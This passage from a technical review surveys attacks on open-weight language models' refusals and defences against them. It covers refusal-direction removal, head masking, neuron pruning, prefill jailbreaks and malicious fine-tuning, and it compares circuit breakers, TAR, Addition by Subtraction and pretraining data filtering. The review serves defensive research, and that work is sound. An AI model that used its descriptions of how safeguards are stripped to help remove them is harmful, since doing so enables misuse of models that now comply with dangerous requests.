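Each area counts separately, so a model could be L1 for manipulation and L3 for cyberattacks, and a modest overall ranking would not exempt it from the stricter review. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek doesn't use a general benchmark ranking for this purpose. According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the company will also publish a model card, a short document on a model's properties and tests, with every general-purpose release. Depending on what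 they contain, these cards could fill part of the gap in its earlier reports.

Concordia AI found the dangerous capabilities of the August version of V4 Pro to be below those of the best open-weight models in every area it tested. If DeepSeek reached the same conclusion, the model would be L1 in every area and would need only the usual assessment. But its safety score also fell by 40 to 65 points under jailbreaks. The tiers are based on capabilities, so weak resistance to jailbreaks doesn't move a model to a higher one. Any check of that resistance has to be part of the assessment itself.

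Switching off filters is also a weaker test than removing refusals. A model may refuse well without filters and still stop refusing after someone edits out its refusal direction or trains it on ten examples. To learn what such a person could do with the weights, DeepSeek would need a test like OpenAI's worst-case retraining.

Because a model's tier depends on comparison with other models, it can also fall while the model stays the same. Suppose DeepSeek holds back a model as L3 in January. If closed models have overtaken it by the summer, it becomes L2, and if another company releases stronger weights, it becomes L1. There is a case for this, since releasing a model adds less danger when a stronger one is already available. But the rule then allows risk to grow step by step as developers keep pace with each other, which is the problem Wallace and colleagues described.

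Much of the policy depends on the judgment of people inside the company. They have to choose which benchmarks establish a tier, and that choice can matter a lot. In CAISI's results on V4 Pro, one selection of benchmarks put the model two months behind the frontier and another put it eight months behind. For L2 and L3 models, a committee decides whether a safety margin is "sufficient". It has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's own management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such commitments when those commitments conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek's decision to let Concordia AI publish unflattering results is a good sign, but the policy is too new for anyone to have seen it stop a release.

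### Beside the laboratory results

The public tests and the white-box studies have complementary weaknesses. FAR.AI's test shows that a person with a copied prompt could get harmful answers from a large model in May 2026, but it gives no evidence about the mechanism. Arditi and colleagues showed a mechanism by removing and adding a direction, but in far less capable models.

In Wu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek LLM 7B from 2023 complied with 29% of unmodified JailbreakBench requests, while the newer V4 Pro service blocked every direct request that FAR.AI sent. The two tests used different requests and the service may have had filters, so the model itself may have improved less than it appears. Both models complied with most requests under attack, DeepSeek LLM 7B after changes to its attention heads and V4 Pro after a change of prompt.

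The attack that writes the start of the answer offers the most direct connection. Kwon traced a similar jailbreak in Qwen 2.5 1.5B mostly to the model's general tendency to continue a text the way it began. The attack's success on V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that much larger models still have this tendency, but it doesn't show that the same layers or heads are responsible.

V4 Pro's weights are public, so researchers could run the model on the same requests with and without the public jailbreak and check whether the jailbreak lowers the activation along a refusal direction, as optimised suffixes do in small models. They could then restore the activation and see whether refusals return. CAISI has already run V4 Pro on servers it rented, so the experiment is possible, but it needs data-centre graphics cards that few of the university groups behind the white-box studies can afford.

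## Experiments with defences

Developers can protect a downloaded model only through training before release, so researchers have tried to train models whose refusals survive an attack. Some attackers only send prompts, some change activations or delete neurons, and some retrain the model. A defence built against one kind of attack often fails against the others. Defences are also hard to compare because the original papers on four well-known ones shared no standard set of tests, as *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out.

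### Attackers who send prompts

Circuit breakers, which Zou and others introduced in 2024, disrupt the model's processing of harmful text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a version that adds small trainable matrices to several layers. If $\mathbf{a}_0$ is an activation in the original model and $\mathbf{a}$ is the same activation in the new one, training minimises a loss of the form

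$$c_1\,\underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}_0)\big)}_{\text{on harmful text}} \;+\; c_2\,\underbrace{\lVert\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}_0\rVert}_{\text{on harmless text}}$$

If a harmful text produced the activation (1, 2) before training, training pushes the new activation towards one at right angles to it, such as (2, −1). On harmless text, any change from the original activation adds to the loss. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative weight of the two goals.

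Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B with 440 harmful requests, each rewritten in ten ways, such as role-play or an appeal to an expert's authority. The attacks' success rate fell from 48% to 16%, and scores on two common-sense tests changed by less than 2 points. The defended model refused 4% of 100 harmless requests containing alarming words (such as how to "kill" a Python program), compared with 5% before. The 4% figure is biased in favour of circuit breakers because their training data included the requests in this test. The rewritten prompts were also standard ones that nobody had adapted to the defence.

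Huang and colleagues took a different approach. They had found that masking about 50 heads was enough to make Llama 3 8B comply, so they tried to make refusal depend on more heads. During safety training, they switch off each head at random with a probability of one half, and double the output of the remaining heads to keep the average total the same. If refusal relied on eight particular heads, all eight would be on in only one training pass out of 256, so the model has to learn to refuse without them. The training minimises

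$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{dropout}}(y|x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

where $y$ is the original model's own answer to request $x$. All heads stay on for harmless requests, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so those requests count for more. The table shows the share of harmful answers before and after training, as judged by Llama Guard 3. AutoDAN-HGA evolves its prompts over many generations, SI-GCG is a refinement of GCG, and the third attack uses the model's token probabilities to guide a random search.

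| Model | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

On seven standard tests of ability, no score fell by more than 2.5 points. Needless refusals were already common and hardly changed. On a set of harmless requests chosen to provoke refusals, Llama 3 refused 63% before the training and 60% after it. Huang and colleagues also masked heads in the trained models, and harmful answers increased much more slowly than they had before the training.

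These are large improvements over the original models, but any extra safety training might have produced some of the gain. A comparison with the same training without dropout would show how much. All three attacks were existing methods that nobody had redesigned to exploit the defence.

### Attackers who change activations or delete neurons

Latent adversarial training prepares a model for altered activations by altering them during training. In each round, researchers search for a small change $\delta$ to the activations $\mathbf{a}$ that makes refusal as unlikely as possible, then adjust the parameters $\theta$ to bring the refusal back:

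$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ -\log p_\theta\big(\text{refusal}\mid x,\ \mathbf{a}+\delta\big)$$

The limit $\epsilon$ keeps the change small enough that the model still works. It also limits the protection, since an attacker can make a larger change or choose a different layer. O'Brien and colleagues added this training to circuit breakers in tests of dangerous biology knowledge. The combination performed about as well as circuit breakers alone and resisted some prompt attacks somewhat better.

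Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT, 2024) removes the refusal direction while the model processes harmful requests, much as Arditi and colleagues did, and trains the model to refuse anyway. This takes less computing time than searching for attacks, but it prepares the model for only one kind of change.

Another defence changes the refusal itself. Safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer, which makes refusal easy to remove. In 2025, Abu Shairah and others fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and two small Qwen 2.5 models on extended refusals, which discuss the request and give reasons before declining it. They reported that removing the refusal direction then lowered refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% in ordinary models. A longer refusal spreads the signal over more tokens, but an attacker who knew of this training could look for a direction at those later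 tokens too.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's defence, Addition by Subtraction, first ranks the neurons that respond most differently to closely matched harmful and harmless requests. It then trains the model with DPO to prefer refusals while deleting more and more of the ranked neurons, starting with the highest-ranked. By the end, the model has to refuse without any of them. The researchers then restore the neurons, so the finished model should have both the old refusal mechanism and a new one.

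The method weakened TwinBreak, the pruning attack that supplied the ranking, on all four models tested. TwinBreak's StrongREJECT score fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on Llama 3 8B, from 0.74 to 0.33 on Llama 3.2 3B, from 0.79 to 0.13 on Qwen3 4B, and from 0.71 to 0.23 on Gemma 2 2B. These scores use the most harmful answer to each request from five rounds of pruning. On Gemma, the same training without any deletion lowered the score only to 0.52, and deleting random neurons lowered it only to 0.50. These controls are good evidence that the benefit depends on deleting the right neurons and doesn't come just from extra safety training.

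The researchers also compared several defences on Llama 3 8B. Deep Refusal is an earlier defence trained specifically against removal of the refusal direction. The prompt column shows a success rate, and the next three columns show StrongREJECT scores.

| Defence | Rewritten prompts | Direction removed | Pruned by TwinBreak | Pruned by NeuroStrike | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
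| None | 48% | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 5% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 22% | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 48% |
| Addition by Subtraction | 18% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 1% |

Circuit breakers stopped most of the damage from TwinBreak but almost none from the other pruning method, so a test with only TwinBreak would have made them look robust to pruning in general. Deep Refusal resisted all four attacks, but it also refused nearly half of the harmless requests.

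Addition by Subtraction has the best overall results in the table, but its lead in the last column deserves some scepticism because the model was trained on requests very similar to those in the test. The researchers took one set of 250 harmless requests, trained on 150 and tested on the other 100. The defence had little effect on the model's abilities. On Llama 3 8B, the TruthfulQA score rose by 14 points, and no score on the other four tests fell by as much as 4.

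They also tried an attacker who knows about the defence and prunes for 15 rounds instead of 5. The scores rose to between 0.25 and 0.39, still well below those of the undefended models. But this attacker only prunes for longer, and one who searched for heads and neurons together, as Yu and colleagues did, might find the new mechanism. The defence was also not designed to stop retraining.

### Attackers who retrain the model

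Tamper-resistant training, known as TAR, rehearses retraining before release. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, give its objective, which in simplified form is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

In each round, the developer simulates an attack by retraining the model on harmful answers for several steps, then uses the DPO loss to measure whether the retrained model still prefers refusals. The developer then adjusts the parameters from before the attack so that the next attack will do less damage. A second term in the training loss keeps the model's answers and activations on harmless text close to what they were.

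*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and presented it as the first method to withstand the attacks in its evaluation. Later that year, Qi and others re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a defence that pushes the activations for harmful answers towards random noise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. According to Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues in *A Few Steps Further* (2026), small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed, training software, prompt template or data, were enough to overturn the original conclusions.

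A random seed fixes, among other things, the order in which the model sees the training examples. An attacker can try as many seeds as they like and keep the best result, so a defender who sees the attack fail with one seed has learned very little about whether the defence works.

Zloczower and colleagues looked at an even simpler change, training for longer. They sorted fifteen defences by what each prepares for.

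| What the defence does | Examples | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps refusals stable under small changes to weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Longer training makes larger changes |
| Removes useful structure from activations on harmful text | RepNoise | Training can build new structure |
| Rehearses a short attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | The real attack can be longer |
| Makes learning harmful answers damage other abilities | SEAM, SDD | Nothing maintains the link after release |

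They then applied six defences separately to each of four models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and attacked every defended model at three learning rates. In all 72 cases, the attack made the defended model more harmful, raising its StrongREJECT score by 0.37 on average. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama 3.1 scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after the attack, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

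The 72 increases varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. Some attacks also damaged the model. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate, with ability measured as average accuracy on four standard tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | Ability before | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama 2 7B | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr 7B | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
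| VAA, Qwen3 8B | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr 7B | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attacker gained a useful harmful model in the Vaccine run, where the model's ability even rose. The attacked Qwen3 model scored about as well as guessing, so it would be of little use to anyone. VAA protected Zephyr but lowered its score from the undefended 0.664, and a developer would have to accept that loss before any attack. Each run used a single seed, so the results for individual defences are less certain than the overall pattern.

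Hossain and colleagues used a stronger attacker, who tries 40 configurations of each attack. The attacker keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. They tested published versions of Llama 3 8B defended with circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, ReFAT, TAR and CRL, an extension of circuit breakers. At least one attack raised every model's StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The model defended with CRL reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

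TAR lowered the worst result by 0.12, the only clear improvement. But the model defended with TAR scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Of the 27 points lost, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. The limit on lost ability applies to the defended model, so an attacker who defeats TAR ends up with a poor model, and TAR protects against misuse partly by making the model worse for everyone.

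Hossain and colleagues got no better results when they applied seven defences themselves. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on Qwen3 8B. Two other defences reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten options, but harmfulness under attack still averaged at least 0.70.

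An attacker can also defeat a defence against retraining without retraining the model. Kuo and colleagues applied TAR and SEAM to Llama 3.1 8B and then removed the refusal direction. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of requests, and the MMLU score before the attack.

| Model | BeaverTails, no attack | BeaverTails, direction removed | AdvBench, no attack | AdvBench, direction removed | MMLU |
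|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13% | 85% | 5% | 97% | 68.0 |
| With SEAM | 2% | 73% | 0% | 96% | 63.0 |
| With TAR | 5% | 26% | 4% | 62% | 47.4 |

These rates count a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit works, which favours the attacker. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rates against SEAM were still 58% and 84%, while those against TAR dropped to 6% and 30%. It is unclear how well TAR resists the attack. For the full search on HarmBench, the paper reports a success rate of 33% in one table and 77% in another, and a separate experiment on BeaverTails gives 83%.

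Kuo and colleagues propose adding the missing attack to the training: in each round, they remove the refusal direction and train the model to keep harmful answers improbable even after this edit. On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered the edit's success rate from 99% to 65% but did not reduce that of retraining (76.6% before, 76.8% after). Combining the method with TAR gave success rates of 67% for the edit and 43% for retraining. The latter was the lowest retraining figure in their comparison, but still far from safe. On a small Gemma model, the training also raised needless refusals from 0% to 11%.

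### Knowledge that the model never learned

All of these defences leave harmful knowledge in the model and are meant to stop anyone from getting it out. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered the data before training, removing documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, some with the full data and some with filtered data, and measured the models' knowledge of this biology with harmless stand-in questions from WMDP.

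The filter first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discards all of these, about 8% of the documents used in the main part of training. Another version sends some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which keeps the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The standard test would have been a poor measure, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

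Next, the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for all 10,000 steps, whereas earlier defences had typically failed within several hundred. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid the protection from circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

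Missing knowledge is harder to restore than a suppressed behaviour because the model has more to learn. A model that refuses to explain a procedure may already contain every step, so retraining only has to remove the refusal. Ten examples were enough to make Llama 2 comply with requests on subjects the examples didn't cover. Facts don't generalise in that way. A model learns little about one virus from ten papers on another, so an attacker has to supply most of the missing material.

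O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise technical knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. They point to studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak, perhaps because a model needs some familiarity with bad behaviour to avoid it. Teaching false facts did not work as a substitute for filtering. When they added deliberately wrong biology documents to the training data, the filtered models' scores often went up.

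A person can also put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. No defence they tested, including the combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

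The value of such an attack depends on how much the model adds to the text. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it, though the model may still help by explaining it or combining it with other papers.

Wallace and colleagues saw little benefit from roughly halving some of the biology data for OpenAI's gpt-oss, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' result. Half of a large collection may contain most of the same facts, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on the subject. Their models were also much weaker, had no chat training and answered only test questions, so it is unknown how well strict filtering would hold up in a model that can infer the missing details from general biology.

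### Whether a safeguard in the weights can last

Some researchers doubt that any safeguard in downloadable weights can last. The defender must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can study the released model before choosing an attack. Zloczower and colleagues' results fit this argument, since each defence covered a limited set of attacks and longer training usually fell outside that set. Dombrowski and colleagues write that there are few ways to defend open-weight models and many ways to compromise them. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a defence which leaves harmful knowledge in place will remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

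Others think it is worthwhile to make safeguards harder to remove. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* argues that progress is tractable, and some later evidence supports a modest version of that claim. Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence against a weakened attack that used little training and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3 8B, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, all the tuned defences in that experiment failed, with scores of at least 0.82.

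The best evidence that a defence can be made expensive to remove comes from filtering training data. The main obstacle for an attacker is getting good data rather than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues' own attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre graphics cards, and they accept that a person who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably manage thousands. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, although they are only harmless stand-ins. An attacker who needed equally good material on a real weapon might have to pay experts, some of whom would refuse or report the request.

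The strongest objection to relying on the cost of removing a safeguard is that only one person has to pay it. If removal costs $50,000 and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $5 per person. A safeguard that takes more time or money to remove may therefore delay the first altered copy without greatly limiting how many people use it. The delay can still be useful if it lasts for months, but in most of the retraining experiments it lasted at most a few thousand training steps.

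Resistance is more clearly useful when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model for customer service isn't trying to defeat its safeguards, so it won't search through 40 configurations for a way to do so. Hossain and colleagues found that, after harmless fine-tuning, the model defended with CRL had an average score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended one, although CRL gave almost no protection against malicious attacks.

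Much of the two sides' evidence concerns different things, so they disagree less than they first seem to. The evidence that safeguards fail comes mostly from attempts to protect a model's refusals, which take very little effort to remove. Safeguards have proved hard to remove mostly when the model lacks the harmful knowledge itself. Even for such models, O'Brien and colleagues describe 10,000 steps of fine-tuning as not very much in absolute terms, and they argue for filtering training data as one layer of protection among several.

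### Defences on current large models

None of these experiments applied a defence to a model with more than about 8 billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues attacked two larger models, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B, but without defences. Retraining on harmful answers gave the larger models StrongREJECT scores of 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B models of the same families, so size alone evidently gives no protection.

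Filtering is the only one of these methods that developers have publicly linked to leading models. By August 2025, according to O'Brien and colleagues, several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had mentioned that they filter harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these filters was strict enough to produce the effect seen in the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

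The other methods have practical problems at that scale. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. Addition by Subtraction uses DPO, which keeps two copies of the model in memory. For Muse Spark Open, the two copies would take up about 3.3 terabytes before training began. Few universities could provide that much memory, but the company that trained the model could. Addition by Subtraction also assumes a fixed list of safety neurons, so it would need some changes to work on the newest models, which select different parts of the network for different tokens.

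A developer could add circuit breakers or Addition by Subtraction to a finished model shortly before release. Developers must decide to filter data before pretraining starts, so filtering can't protect a model that has already learned the material or change the capable open-weight models people have already downloaded.
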